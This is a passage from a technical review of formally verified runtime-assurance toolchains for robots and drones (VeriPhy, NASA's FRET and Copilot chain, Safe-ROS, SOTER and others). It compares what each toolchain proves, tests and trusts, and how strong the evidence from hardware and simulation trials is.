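A team can prove a design safe and still build a robot that crashes. In the design for the wall robot, stopping from 2 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 2²/(2 × 4), or half a metre. If a programmer copies this formula into C but declares the speed and the braking rate as integers, the program rounds the result down to zero, and the DM leaves no room for braking. The proof still holds for the design, but it doesn't cover this program. A faulty compiler could introduce a similar error even when the source code is correct.

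SOTER's theorem covers only the design, because SOTER's compiler has not been proved correct. The PVS proofs by Slagel and colleagues are also about models. Other toolchains extend the proof closer to the running code, though they differ a lot in what they prove between the design and the code.

### VeriPhy's model and monitors

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, describe a toolchain that addresses all three claims. The user starts with a hybrid program, which combines a controller's decisions with differential equations for the robot's motion. In their example, a robot drives straight towards an obstacle at distance *d*:

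```
drive:   if d ≥ T·V, choose any speed v from 0 to V
stop:    set v to 0
motion:  d shrinks at rate v, for at most T seconds
```

*T* is the longest time between two control cycles, and *V* is the top speed. In each cycle the robot drives or stops, and then it moves. The safety claim is

*d* ≥ 0 → [(control; motion)\*] *d* ≥ 0

The square brackets mean "after every possible run", and the asterisk allows any number of cycles. The claim holds because the robot drives only if it has room for *T* seconds at top speed. The team proved the claim in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid programs. According to Platzer's *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), researchers have also used KeYmaera X on railway systems and on ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system.

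The model assumes that the robot can stop instantly. At 2 m/s with *T* = 0.15 s, the rule would let the wall robot drive until it was 0.3 metres away, but it needs 0.5 metres to brake. Bohrer and colleagues therefore tested the model on a very slow robot.

ModelPlex, a feature of KeYmaera X, turns the proved model into two formulas that a program can check while the robot is running:

- The controller monitor accepts a proposed speed *v*⁺ if *d* ≥ *TV* and 0 ≤ *v*⁺ ≤ *V*, or if *v*⁺ = 0.
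- The plant monitor accepts a new distance reading *d*⁺, taken *t*⁺ seconds later, if *t*⁺ ≤ *T* and *d*⁺ ≥ *v*(*T* − *t*⁺).

Control engineers call the physical system the "plant". The condition on *d*⁺ requires the robot to have enough room to drive at its current speed until the end of the period. It is looser than the exact equation, *d*⁺ = *d* − *vt*⁺, because readings from a real sensor would almost always violate that equation. The looser condition also allows some unexpected changes. If an obstacle jumps from 50 centimetres away to 10, a slow robot still has room to stop, so the plant monitor accepts the reading.

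VeriPhy runs the two monitors in a loop called a sandbox. In each cycle, the AC proposes a speed and the controller monitor checks it. The sandbox sends that speed to the motors if it passes, or the fallback's speed of zero if it fails. The sandbox then reads the sensors and runs the plant monitor. Because the DM and the SC act in the same cycle, the SC doesn't have to wait for a later one, so VeriPhy needs to look ahead only one period, while SOTER needs to look ahead two.

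Any conservatism in the model carries over to the monitor. With *V* = 25 cm/s and *T* = 220 ms, the controller monitor rejects every speed above zero once the robot is within 5.5 centimetres of the obstacle. A robot moving at 5 cm/s would cover only 1.1 centimetres before the next check, but the model's test uses the top speed instead of the proposed one. To get a less conservative monitor, the user has to change the model and prove it again.

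### Real numbers on a 32-bit processor

The safety proof uses real numbers, which a processor can only approximate. VeriPhy represents each quantity as an interval between two 32-bit whole numbers. When it adds two intervals, it rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, and it replaces any result that doesn't fit in 32 bits with infinity. The true value therefore always lies inside the interval.

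A comparison of intervals can be true, false or unknown. For example, if the distance is between 5.4 and 5.6 centimetres, the program can't determine whether it is at least 5.5. VeriPhy treats "unknown" as a failed check, so the controller monitor stops the robot. Bohrer and colleagues prove that whenever the interval calculation gives a definite answer, that answer is also correct for the real numbers.

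Their choice of units made rounding unnecessary on the robot. They measured time in milliseconds, speed in millimetres per second and distance in micrometres, so multiplying a time by a speed gives a whole number of micrometres. The 5.5-centimetre threshold is 220 × 250 = 55,000 micrometres, and the longest distance in the experiment, 75 centimetres, needs only 20 of the 32 bits.

The intervals could also represent sensor error, but the program stores each reading as an interval of zero width, as if the sensor were exact. The robot's laser could be off by 3 centimetres, so the team added a separate safety margin of about the same size.

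### The chain of proofs

Several theorem provers contribute to the final result:

1. KeYmaera X proves that the model and the sandbox are safe.
2. A proof checker, itself verified in the prover Isabelle/HOL, checks the exported KeYmaera X proof again. Isabelle/HOL also contains the proof about intervals.
3. In a third prover, HOL4, the team proves that a program written in the language CakeML implements the sandbox.
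4. The CakeML compiler translates the program into machine code. Its developers have proved that the machine code behaves as the source program does.

The proofs in the second step contain about 200,000 steps, and checking the robot example took 6.5 seconds. The team did the general proofs about intervals and the CakeML program once, for all sandboxes, so a user only has to prove the model.

The trusted base is smaller than SOTER's, but it still includes the small cores of Isabelle/HOL and HOL4, a hand-written parser, and definitions that the team translated by hand between the two provers. The proof checker also accepts statements of pure arithmetic unchecked because checking them would be too slow.

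The C code that connects the sandbox to the robot is the part most open to error. The user has to supply six functions, including ones that read the sensors and set the motors. If these functions used centimetres per second throughout instead of millimetres per second, the stopping threshold would shrink from 5.5 centimetres to 0.55, and every proof would still succeed. Like SOTER, VeriPhy also assumes that the AC cannot overwrite the sandbox's memory. If the machine code runs out of memory, it may exit with an error, and the guarantee then ends.

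### When the plant monitor fires

A failed controller monitor check is harmless because a proof covers the fallback in that situation. A failed plant monitor check means that the real world no longer matches the model, perhaps because the brakes have failed or an obstacle is moving towards the robot. The sandbox then exits its loop and calls a function that reports the violation. User-written code may try to rescue the robot, but no proof covers this code, since the proof relied on the physics that has just turned out to be wrong.

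The plant monitor also checks the clock, which SOTER's generated code does not do. If a cycle takes 300 milliseconds instead of the permitted 220, *t*⁺ exceeds *T* and the monitor reports it. The report comes only after the delay, when a robot moving at 25 cm/s has already driven 2 cm further than the proof allowed. To keep the cycles regular, the program clears unused memory after every cycle instead of at unpredictable moments.

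The team tried the sandbox on a GoPiGo3, a small robot built around a Raspberry Pi. Its top speed is 25 cm/s, and it stops from that speed in about 2.5 cm. The team subtracted this distance from the sensor reading, which made the assumption of instant stopping nearly true. The control cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly because the distance sensor had only a Python driver.

The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove straight at it. One AC kept a constant speed and stopped in time. The other deliberately accelerated to maximum speed near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres away. When the obstacle retreated, the robot followed it, and when the obstacle approached, the robot stopped before reaching it.

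In simulation, Bohrer and colleagues added large sensor errors and obstacles that attacked the robot, and the plant monitor detected both. They write that the fallback then kept the robot safe, but in a plot caption they mention a collision caused by the environment; either outcome is consistent with the theorem.

### A car that follows waypoints

In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) applied VeriPhy to a vehicle that accelerates, brakes and steers along arcs and straight lines. This is much closer to a car than a robot that moves in a straight line and stops instantly. A planner gives the vehicle a series of waypoints, each with a curvature *k* and a speed range from *v*_l to *v*_h. Because no car follows an arc exactly, the model widens the path and the waypoint by a tolerance ε.

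The AC proposes an acceleration *a*, and the monitor predicts where it would lead. On a straight road, a car driving at speed *v* may use *a* if it would stay below *v*_h until the next check, or if

*vT* + *aT*²/2 + ((*v* + *aT*)² − *v*_h²)/2*B* + ε ≤ distance to the waypoint

*B* is the maximum braking rate. As with the wall robot, the test adds the distance covered before the next check to the braking distance, but the car only has to slow down to *v*_h. Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s and must slow to 5 m/s, with *B* = 4 m/s², *T* = 0.1 s and ε = 1 m. At 11.5 metres from the waypoint, the car may hold its speed, which requires 11.4 metres, but it may not accelerate at 2 m/s², which would require 11.9 metres. A matching test covers the lower speed limit. Curves multiply the required distance by (1 + |*k*|ε)², which is at most 4.

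The safety theorem guarantees that the car's speed is within the limits whenever the car is within ε of its waypoint. The proof also shows that the car stays near its path. It does not cover obstacles, so the car avoids collisions only if the planner chose a safe path. A second theorem shows that as long as the car is moving forward and the waypoint is still ahead, some sequence of permitted accelerations takes it there within the speed limits, though a given AC may fail to find such a sequence.

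These proofs took more work than those for the first robot. The safety theorem needed 279 manual interactions with KeYmaera X, and the second theorem needed 589. The prover completed nearly 280,000 other steps automatically. A team with a different car can reuse the proofs by entering its own values for *A* (the maximum acceleration), *B*, *T* and ε, provided the car moves roughly as the model assumes.

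The team tested the monitor in the AirSim driving simulator on three tracks, with ε set to 1 metre. The table compares their most cautious controller, which steers in proportion to its error, with amateur human drivers.

| Track | Driver | Average speed | Controller monitor failures | Plant monitor failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium turns | Controller | 6.3 m/s | 0.1% | 8.2% |
| Medium turns | Human | 9.9 m/s | 1.1% | 41.3% |
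| Tight turns | Controller | 4.0 m/s | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Tight turns | Human | 9.7 m/s | 3.6% | 21.1% |
| Wide, fast curves | Controller | 29.5 m/s | 0.2% | 66% |
| Wide, fast curves | Human | 28.9 m/s | 0.3% | 48% |

There were no safety violations on any track. A cruder controller that only steered hard left or hard right couldn't finish the fast one.

Bohrer and colleagues conclude that the formal guarantees apply most of the time, which is fair for the two slower tracks. On the fast track, the plant monitor failed two thirds of the time, so the car's good record there is mostly a test result that the proof does little to explain. The monitor may only have recorded the failures on this track, because a car that braked at full force at each one could hardly have averaged 29.5 m/s.

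The 2019 work was tested only in simulation, with a trial on a real vehicle left for later, and its proofs assume perfect sensors. The hardware evidence for VeriPhy therefore comes from the GoPiGo3 runs. Rose Bohrer has since moved to a different logic that treats the environment as an opponent in a game. *Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2021) presents Kaisar, a proof language for this logic, and repeats the straight-line and steering examples in it. Bohrer's project page, *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, describes this work as a way to make verified execution more robust and support more kinds of model.

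### One requirement through NASA's tools

VeriPhy's users have to write differential equations, whereas NASA's toolchain starts with requirements that an engineer can write in restricted English. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020) describes how the toolchain began, with monitors for ICAROUS, NASA's software for autonomous drones. Perez, Mavridou and colleagues extended it to ROS 2 in *Monitoring ROS2* (2022).

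Their example is an air taxi with four rotors. Strong wind makes its motors draw more current, and if this lasts too long, the aircraft may not have enough energy to reach its destination. The requirement passes through six forms:

| Form | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Plain English | If a motor draws too much current for 10 seconds in high wind, the current must fall to the threshold or below within 10 seconds. |
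| FRET | Condition: `persisted(10, current_consumption > cc_t & wind_speed > ws_t)`. Timing: within 10 seconds. Response: `current_consumption <= cc_t`. |
| Temporal logic | A formula that refers only to the present and the past |
| Copilot | Streams of values, and a trigger that fires when the formula is false |
| C99 | A function `step()` that checks the latest values and calls `handlerpropROS_001()` if there is a violation |
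| ROS 2 | A node that subscribes to `motor/current` and `windspeed` and publishes violations on `copilot/handlerpropROS_001` |

The engineer writes the first two forms. FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, has separate fields for the condition, the timing and the response, and it draws a diagram of what the requirement means. It then translates the requirement into future-time and past-time temporal logic. The monitor needs the past-time version because it can only use data it has already received.

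A second tool, Ogma, translates the formula into Copilot, a language for writing monitors, and Copilot's compiler generates the C code. Ogma also generates the ROS 2 node that wraps this code. The user only has to supply a file that matches each variable to a topic and a message type.

Filling in FRET's fields forces engineers to decide exactly what they mean. In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) describe working with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on 14 requirements for an aircraft engine controller and ending up with 42. They also note that FRET can automatically translate requirements for Copilot and one model checker, but not for any theorem prover. For a robot arm that grasps spent rocket stages, they had to write the specifications for the program verifier Dafny by hand.

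The generated node only publishes violations, so a team that wants runtime assurance has to add a node that listens for them and switches to an SC. The example requirement would trigger that switch late. The current has to be high for 10 seconds before the deadline starts, and the aircraft then has another 10 seconds to comply, so the first report comes 20 seconds after the current rises. This may be early enough to plan a shorter route, but a rule about avoiding walls would have to detect danger in advance, as SOTER's danger test does.

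The monitor sends an empty message when it detects a violation and sends nothing otherwise. A node that waits for these messages therefore can't distinguish a healthy motor from a crashed monitor, unless a developer adds a regular heartbeat message.

The monitor can also check the wrong duration, even if every translation in the chain is correct. In FRET, the 10 in `persisted(10, ...)` is a number of time steps, and Copilot leaves the real length of a step to the application. The generated node takes a step whenever a message arrives on any of its topics. If the current arrives ten times a second and the wind speed once, the node takes 11 steps a second, and the requirement's "10 seconds" pass in less than one. Perez and colleagues list running the monitors on a fixed clock as a possible extension.

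### Checking the generated C

The two translations that lead to Copilot have weaker evidence of correctness than VeriPhy's. In 2020, the team systematically tested FRET's translation into temporal logic on runs of limited length, and Dutle and colleagues reported work towards a proof in PVS. Perez and colleagues present no proof that Ogma's translation is correct.

*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Experience Report)* (Scott, Dodds and colleagues, 2023) introduced CopilotVerifier, which runs alongside the Copilot compiler. After the compiler produces a C program, CopilotVerifier proves that the translation from Copilot to C was correct for that program. Its developers built it in just under a year, whereas proving a whole compiler correct, as CakeML's developers did, usually takes a large team several years.

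Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, explain the method with a thermostat. The monitor averages the last five temperatures. It calls one function if the average is below 18 °C and another if it is above 21 °C. In Copilot, the temperatures form an endless stream. The C program stores only five, in an array where each new reading overwrites the oldest.

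The verifier shows that the two always agree, by an argument like the one for SOTER's invariant:

- At the start, the array holds the same five values as the stream.
- If they agree before a step, whatever the values are, they agree after it.
- In every step, both versions call the same functions with the same arguments.

For the thermostat, the starting values give 5 small statements to prove, and the steps give another 44. An automatic solver proves all 49. Thirty of the 44 only establish that the program never reads or writes outside the array. The user normally doesn't have to add anything to the monitor.

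While testing the verifier on Copilot's own examples, the team found several bugs in the compiler, including memory errors and wrong C code. In one case, Copilot defined the sign of zero as 0, but the generated C returned 1. A monitor that used this function would have deviated from its specification only at zero, which ordinary tests can easily miss. Copilot's developers have fixed all the reported bugs.

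A C program can be equivalent to its Copilot version and still crash, since both may perform an operation with no defined result, such as dividing by zero. In its strict mode, the verifier rejects any monitor that might perform such an operation. In the other mode, it accepts the C program if it fails on the same inputs as the Copilot version. A team that relies on the monitor in flight should want the strict mode.

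CopilotVerifier translates the C program into LLVM, an intermediate language that some compilers use, and analyses the result, so the proof does not cover machine code. The final translation for the robot's processor remains in the trusted base, as does any other C compiler the team uses for the real build.

Scott and colleagues distinguish this kind of verification from validation, which checks whether the monitor enforces the property people wanted. A proof about the compiler can't reveal a wrong threshold or duration. In the longer term, the team wants to produce evidence that a human auditor will accept, so the verifier can print a plain description of each statement it has proved. They plan to improve the format with auditors.

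NASA uses Copilot for experimental drones and rovers. *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification*, by Goodloe, Perez and Scott, describes how Copilot grew from research software into an official NASA engineering tool whose monitors can be certified as safety-critical flight software. According to Hackage's *Copilot* page, the generated code runs in constant time and memory. The verifier is available on Hackage as an add-on, *copilot-verifier*, whose releases include version 4.5.1.

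### Safe-ROS and the five-centimetre rule

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) also start from a requirement in FRET, but their system acts on a violation. They built it for an AgileX Scout Mini, a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. The AC is the standard ROS 1 navigation software. The safety system's only requirement is that the robot stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres.

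Three pieces of software enforce this rule. A Java program reads the LiDAR and reports "too close" if the smallest distance is below 0.05 metres. A single-rule agent written in Gwendolen (a language for programs that reason with explicit beliefs) then requests a stop and records that the robot has stopped. Finally, a Python node called `cmd_vel_interceptor` sits between the navigation software and the wheels and replaces velocity commands with zero.

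The team checked the agent with AJPF, a model checker that explores every possible run of the agent program. AJPF can't express deadlines, so "immediately" became "eventually":

G(too_close → F stopped)

G means "always" and F means "at some point from now on". The formula therefore has no deadline, and a robot that hits the wall and stops a minute later satisfies it. In practice, the robot has to stop before it reaches the wall. With the wall robot's brakes and no delay in the stop command, a robot can stop within 5 centimetres only if it is driving at 0.63 m/s or less. A delay of 100 milliseconds lowers the limit to about 0.35 m/s. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge the missing deadline and leave real-time verification to future work.

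The formula also concerns the agent's beliefs. AJPF checked that if the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. The agent adds the belief "stopped" itself, right after issuing the request, so the property would hold even if the wheels were still turning. The test environment printed in the paper generates "stopped" at random but never "too close". If the full environment never generates "too close" either, the property holds trivially because its condition never arises.

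The team modeled the interceptor in Dafny, which proves that a program meets its stated conditions. They proved that the model sends zero velocity when there is a stop request and otherwise passes the command on unchanged. The robot runs the Python code, though, and only the programmers' care ensures that it matches the model.

The interceptor and the Dafny model seem to differ in how the robot starts again. Benjumea and colleagues write that the interceptor resumes normal driving when no new stop requests arrive, which would require some kind of timeout. The Dafny model has no timeout and clears the request only when it receives the message "false". The agent's published code only sends "true", so a robot that followed the model would stay stopped permanently. The model also produces an output only when a new command arrives, so it sends no stop command if the navigation software crashes.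 ROSMonitoring's monitors also wait for a new message before producing an output when they rewrite messages.

The AC and the safety system are meant to run on separate computers with separate sensors. In the prototype they share one computer and one LiDAR, so a LiDAR fault would affect both. They do use different programming languages, and the agent runs outside ROS.

The team tested the whole system in simulation and in the laboratory. In a simulated waste store, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. It came too close to walls and objects so often that the team adjusted the navigation software to keep its paths away from them. The safety system still intervened several times. In the laboratory, the team placed cones and barrels away from their mapped positions and moved some while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the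 threshold.

These results are encouraging for a prototype, but Benjumea and colleagues report no speeds or stopping distances, which are needed given the missing deadline. They also note that stopping isn't always safe, for example if the robot stops next to a hazard. Safe-ROS has no SC that could drive the robot away from the hazard.

### What each toolchain proves, tests and trusts

The table counts CopilotVerifier as part of NASA's chain, although a team has to choose to run it.

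| Toolchain | Proves | Tests | Trusts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VeriPhy | The model is safe, and the machine code of the monitors and the fallback implements it | A slow robot on hardware; a car in simulation | Sensors and motors, the user's C functions, memory isolation, the provers' cores and arithmetic; for the car, also the planner's waypoints |
| NASA's chain | The generated C matches the Copilot monitor | FRET's translation into temporal logic | The requirement and its timing, Ogma, the ROS 2 node, the C compiler, and whatever responds to a violation |
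| Safe-ROS | An agent that believes it is too close eventually believes it has stopped; a model of the interceptor replaces commands correctly | The whole system, in simulation and in a laboratory | The LiDAR and the Java code that reads it, the match between the Python code and its model, the stopping distance, ROS, the operating system and the shared computer |

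## What trials on drones and ground robots showed

All the toolchains described so far rely on unproven assumptions about things such as sensors, brakes or stopping distances. Trials can check these assumptions. In most published trials, the robot stayed safe and slowed only moderately. However, many of the hardest tests took place only in simulation, and in the most detailed trial on a real robot, a safety margin that worked in theory was far too small.

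### SOTER's drone on a short course

Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on a 3DR Iris, a small quadcopter with the PX4 autopilot, and on a detailed model of the same drone in the Gazebo simulator. In the main experiment, the advanced controller (AC) was PX4's motion primitives. These overshoot into obstacles on their own, so the team did not need to inject a fault.

The team designed the SC with FaSTrack. A full drone model has twelve state variables, but the team left out rotation about the vertical axis, which reduced the number to ten and made the computation manageable. FaSTrack gave a tracking error bound of 0.313 metres. The team widened every obstacle by this distance before planning routes, so the planner could not use gaps narrower than about 63 centimetres. Both controllers ran every 10 milliseconds, and the decision period was between 50 and 100 milliseconds, shorter than the 150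 milliseconds in the published code.

The drone took about 10 seconds to fly from the first waypoint to the fourth with the advanced controller alone, 14 with the runtime assurance module and 24 with the safe controller alone. The module therefore added about 4 seconds, compared with 14 for using the safe controller throughout. These comparisons favor the advanced controller, because it can hit an obstacle on this course.

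Assuming each controller flew at a constant speed, these times imply that the SC covered roughly 29% of the distance and had control for almost 7 of the 14 seconds. In the 104-hour stress test, the ACs had control more than 96% of the time. The SC's share of flight time thus depends heavily on the route, and neither figure would carry over to a different one.

Desai and colleagues injected faults into the motion planner by altering its code so that some plans passed through obstacles. The planner used the Open Motion Planning Library (OMPL) implementation of RRT*, an algorithm that searches for a path by growing a tree of random points. According to one version of their paper, the programmer attached an assumption to the topic that carries motion plans, that no plan collides with an obstacle, and the system ignored any attempt to publish a plan that violated it.

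The drone stayed safe, but the team does not report how many bad plans the planner produced, and the description mentions no fallback planner. If the faulty planner had produced only bad plans, the drone would have been left with its old plan or none.

To test the battery module, the team replaced the real battery reading with an artificial one that fell steadily, and the SC landed the drone when the reading got low. A video from Desai and colleagues shows a related test in which a drone visits numbered cards and its battery is assumed to last for only three visits. The drone always returned to the charging point before a fourth visit, and sometimes earlier than it had to.

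The team ran SOTER's generated code on the real Iris drone in similar experiments, including a battery test, and published videos. The stress test and most of the paper's graphs come from simulation. The team doesn't report how many real flights it made or say that the three course times came from the real drone.

### A wall missing from the planner's map

Another SOTER video shows a drone exploring a space with a wall that its planner has no information about. When the drone gets too close to the wall, the safe controller brings it back to the middle, and the advanced controller resumes exploring. A wall-avoidance test of SOTER's ROS version used the same idea, with a decision module that looked one or two waypoints ahead. That test ran only in the Gazebo simulator.

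Shivakumar and colleagues present the result as a plot of two flight paths, which shows that the longer look-ahead keeps the drone further from the walls. They don't report distances, the number of switches or a flight without the DM, so the plot doesn't show how many collisions the longer look-ahead prevents.

The longer look-ahead also leaves more of the area unseen on a surveillance mission, an effect the plot does not measure. If a safe waypoint comes just before a dangerous one, a drone that looks two waypoints ahead turns back before reaching the safe one, while a drone that looks one ahead can still visit it.

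### Adjusting the command instead of switching

In 2023, Llanes and Coogan released a ROS 2 safety filter for drones, described in *A ROS Package for UAV Run Time Assurance with In-the-Loop Reachability*. It runs between the advanced controller (AC) and the PX4 autopilot, and changes the AC's commands only as much as necessary for safety.

The filter relies on a backup controller that, like a spring with a damper, slows the drone and pulls it back to its position at the start of the prediction. Llanes and Coogan assume this position is safe. In each cycle, the filter predicts where the backup controller could take the drone under any disturbance within set limits. Computing the exact set of possible states would take too long, so the filter computes a box that contains all of them. It tracks only two opposite corners of the box, which requires a single simulation of a system with twice as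 many state variables as the drone's model.

The filter then solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*_AC‖² subject to d*Ψ*/d*t* ≥ −*αΨ*

Here *u* is the command (thrust and three rotation rates), and *u*_AC is the command the AC proposes. *Ψ* is the safety margin of the predicted box, and the constant *α* limits how fast that margin may shrink. If *α* is 1 per second and the margin is 0.5 metres, the margin may shrink by at most 0.5 metres per second. Once it reaches zero, it may not shrink at all. If no command satisfies the condition, the filter sends the backup controller's command.

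The AC's task was to fly the drone in a circle. In simulation, two obstacles stood on opposite sides of the circle, and the drone flew around both. The hardware test used a 700-gram quadrotor, a circle of half-metre radius and one spherical obstacle. Motion-capture cameras measured the drone's position, and the operator entered the obstacle's position and size in a parameter file.

The filter did not change the AC's commands for the first 10 seconds. It then altered them until the drone had passed the obstacle at about 20 seconds, and intervened again at about 30 seconds. If the second intervention was for the same obstacle on the next lap, a lap took about 20 seconds and the average speed was only about 0.16 m/s. By comparison, SOTER's simulated drone averaged 4 m/s in its stress test. The filter assumes that the drone reaches any commanded rotation rate instantly, and a flight this slow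 hardly tests that assumption.

Llanes and Coogan write that the whole predicted box should stay in the safe region throughout the prediction. However, their printed formula for *Ψ* takes the largest margin over that time, so it checks only the moment when the margin is largest, and a predicted path that crosses an obstacle could pass. One successful flight isn't enough to establish which version the software uses.

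An earlier filter from the same laboratory dealt with a moving hazard. In *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, Llanes, Abate and Coogan applied it to two drones that might collide with each other. In a hardware demonstration, the filter corrected an AC that would otherwise have caused a collision.

### Two computers on a fixed-wing aircraft

Most Simplex designs guard against bad software, but the computer can also fail. Vivekanandan's University of Kansas thesis, *A Simplex Architecture for Intelligent and Safe Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, puts the AC and the SC on separate computers. The AC runs on a fast Tegra TK1 with Linux and ROS. The SC and the DM run on an Arduino Due, a simple board with a single 80-megahertz core. Simple, slow chips are less prone to errors from cosmic rays, which can flip bits in memory.

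The DM checks twenty times a second whether the AC has sent a command and whether the control surfaces can carry it out. It also checks limits such as the aircraft's stall speed and a maximum altitude of 400 feet. If a check fails, the SC takes over and the DM tries to restart the AC's computer.

The DM does not look ahead. For example, it requires the angle between the wing and the oncoming air to be below 30 degrees, the angle at which this aircraft stalls, so it reacts only when the stall is already beginning. Preventing a stall would require a lower limit that leaves time for the SC to push the nose down.

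Vivekanandan tested the design with the real computers connected to a laptop that simulated the aircraft. He terminated the AC after 100 seconds, and the DM detected the missing output and switched to the SC. The AC restarted at about 130 seconds, but the DM waited for its output to settle before returning control to it. A crash is one of the easiest faults to detect, because the commands stop arriving. The experiment did not include an AC that kept sending plausible but dangerous commands.

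In the real flight, on a DG808 glider, the team disabled both the DM and the SC. Two ACs ran on the fast computer, and an operator on the ground switched between them 270, 350 and 380 seconds into the test. The aircraft's speed, orientation and acceleration showed no sudden jumps. This is useful evidence that controllers can be switched in flight without disturbing the aircraft, but the flight did not test the DM.

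A later version replaced the Arduino with a Pixhawk, an off-the-shelf autopilot. If commands from the fast computer stopped, the Pixhawk would fly the aircraft home to land. This version had no decision module to detect unsafe commands, and Vivekanandan left that for future work.

### A delivery robot with two safe controllers

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* reports a much more thorough hardware trial. It used a prototype robot that delivers parcels along pavements and steers by driving its wheels at different speeds. The safety rule requires the robot to stay within 1.0 metre of its planned path.

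The robot has two SCs, which both use versions of a common method, steering towards a point further along the path. One drives at up to 1 m/s and can recover from a wider range of positions and headings. The other drives at up to 1.5 m/s and recovers faster, but from a smaller range. Every 50 milliseconds, the DM predicts where the AC's command would take the robot and checks whether at least one SC could recover from there. During a recovery, the DM may also switch from the slower SC to the faster one.

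The team injected a fault that reversed the AC's steering, turning the robot away from its path. The first tests used the same simple equations of motion as the safety analysis. Looking ahead one 50-millisecond step was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres in 4,000 runs. With both SCs available, the AC kept control until the robot was on average 0.439 metres off the path, compared with 0.406 metres with only the slower SC and 0.392 metres with only the faster one.

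The team then tested the robot in the Gazebo simulator, where the wheels could slip and the sensors were noisy. With the same one-step look-ahead, the robot strayed up to 3.3 metres. With a ten-step look-ahead, or half a second, it stayed within 0.9 metres in every run, including those with both SCs.

Half a second was not quite enough on the real robot. The table shows the results with both SCs on circles with radii of 5, 2 and about 1.1 metres.

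| Look-ahead | Interventions | Times the robot broke the 1-metre limit | Largest deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 s | 12 | 8 | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 16 | 9 | 1.96 m |
| 0.5 s | 43 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 24 | 0 | 0.58 m |

With either safe controller alone, the robot stayed within the limit at half a second. With both, it failed three times, each time when the decision module switched directly to the faster safe controller during a recovery. This switching had given the advanced controller more freedom in the idealised simulation, but it caused violations on hardware.

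The safety analysis leaves out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. A real robot keeps turning the wrong way for a moment after the SC takes over, and a longer look-ahead makes up for this by triggering the switch earlier. The team found the 0.75-second look-ahead by experiment, so the original proof does not explain why it works. They want to add the missing effects to the analysis and derive the margin from it.

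The team also tested the same robot with a neural network as its AC, trained to imitate a human who had driven the robot by remote control. They ran it three times on an urban test track with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. The largest deviations were 0.37, 0.39 and 0.41 metres. Apart from false alarms at the start and end of the route, the DM intervened about once per run, at a sharp final curve, for no more than 1.05 seconds.

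This is encouraging, but the robot never got halfway to its limit and there was no run without protection, so the network might have completed the curve safely by itself. The three runs mainly show that the DM does not interfere with a competent policy. The evidence that it can protect the robot from a bad policy comes from the runs with reversed steering, where only the 0.75-second look-ahead prevented every violation.

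### Amazon's proposal for warehouse robots

Companies with large fleets could run much bigger trials. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) describes a safety supervisor that Amazon Robotics is developing for robots that carry goods among warehouse workers at up to 2 m/s. The supervisor is still a proposal, and the published slides contain targets but no trial results.

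In the baseline design that Negri analyses, the local safety logic can only let the robot continue or trigger an emergency stop. The supervisor would add intermediate responses, such as slowing the robot down. The proposed rules limit a robot to 1 m/s within two metres of a person and 0.5 m/s within one metre. The supervisor would also check for failing sensors, unfamiliar inputs and slow responses, and resend any safety command that the robot does not acknowledge.

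Some of the targets leave considerable room for failure. When the robot detects a person within its braking distance, it should issue a stop command within 100 milliseconds in 95% of cases and within 150 milliseconds in all of them. At 2 m/s, it travels 20 to 30 centimetres in that time, before the brakes act. Another target is to detect hazards in at least 98% of 50,000 scenarios, which a system could meet while missing hazards in 1,000 of them.

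Negri states that the architecture satisfies all eight of its safety requirements, but Amazon had not yet scheduled the 30-day pilot with 10 robots or the six-month trial with 120.

A trial of that size could reveal problems that a short laboratory test of one robot would miss. In one of Negri's scenarios, 50 robots operate in a system designed for 20, and the delay grows from 22 to 180 milliseconds although no component has failed. In another, a change in lighting lowers the robot's perception accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months.

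### How strong the evidence is

Only two of the drone and robot trials above give enough detail to count automatic interventions on hardware. The Georgia Tech filter intervened twice in the flight that Llanes and Coogan describe. The delivery robot's DM intervened about 300 times across all settings, which makes it by far the best-documented case.

Even for that robot, there were too few interventions to establish a low failure rate. With a look-ahead of 0.75 seconds, the DM intervened 70 times across the runs with one SC and with both, and the robot never broke its limit. If the interventions were independent, a true failure rate of 4% per intervention would still produce no failures in 70 about 6% of the time. They were probably not independent, since they involved the same robot, the same kind of fault and a few circular tracks.

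The trials also took place in easy surroundings. SOTER's drone had a complete map of stationary obstacles and no wind in its main case study, and the Georgia Tech package read its obstacles from a file. The delivery robot's rule concerned only its distance from a path, so the robot did not have to detect obstacles. Motion-capture cameras gave the Georgia Tech drone a far better position estimate than it would have outdoors. These choices make the switching easier to test, but they avoid the perception errors that a DM cannot detect if it uses the same faulty data.

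Each team also chose its own faults, which tended to be ones its monitor was well suited to detect. A crashed AC sends no commands, which the Kansas DM checks for directly. Reversed steering soon increases the robot's distance from the path, which the delivery robot's DM measures. None of these teams reports a trial with a deliberate fault in the DM, the SC or the position estimate that both rely on. An outside tester could design harder tests, such as an AC that stays just inside every limit until the robot is in the worst possible position.

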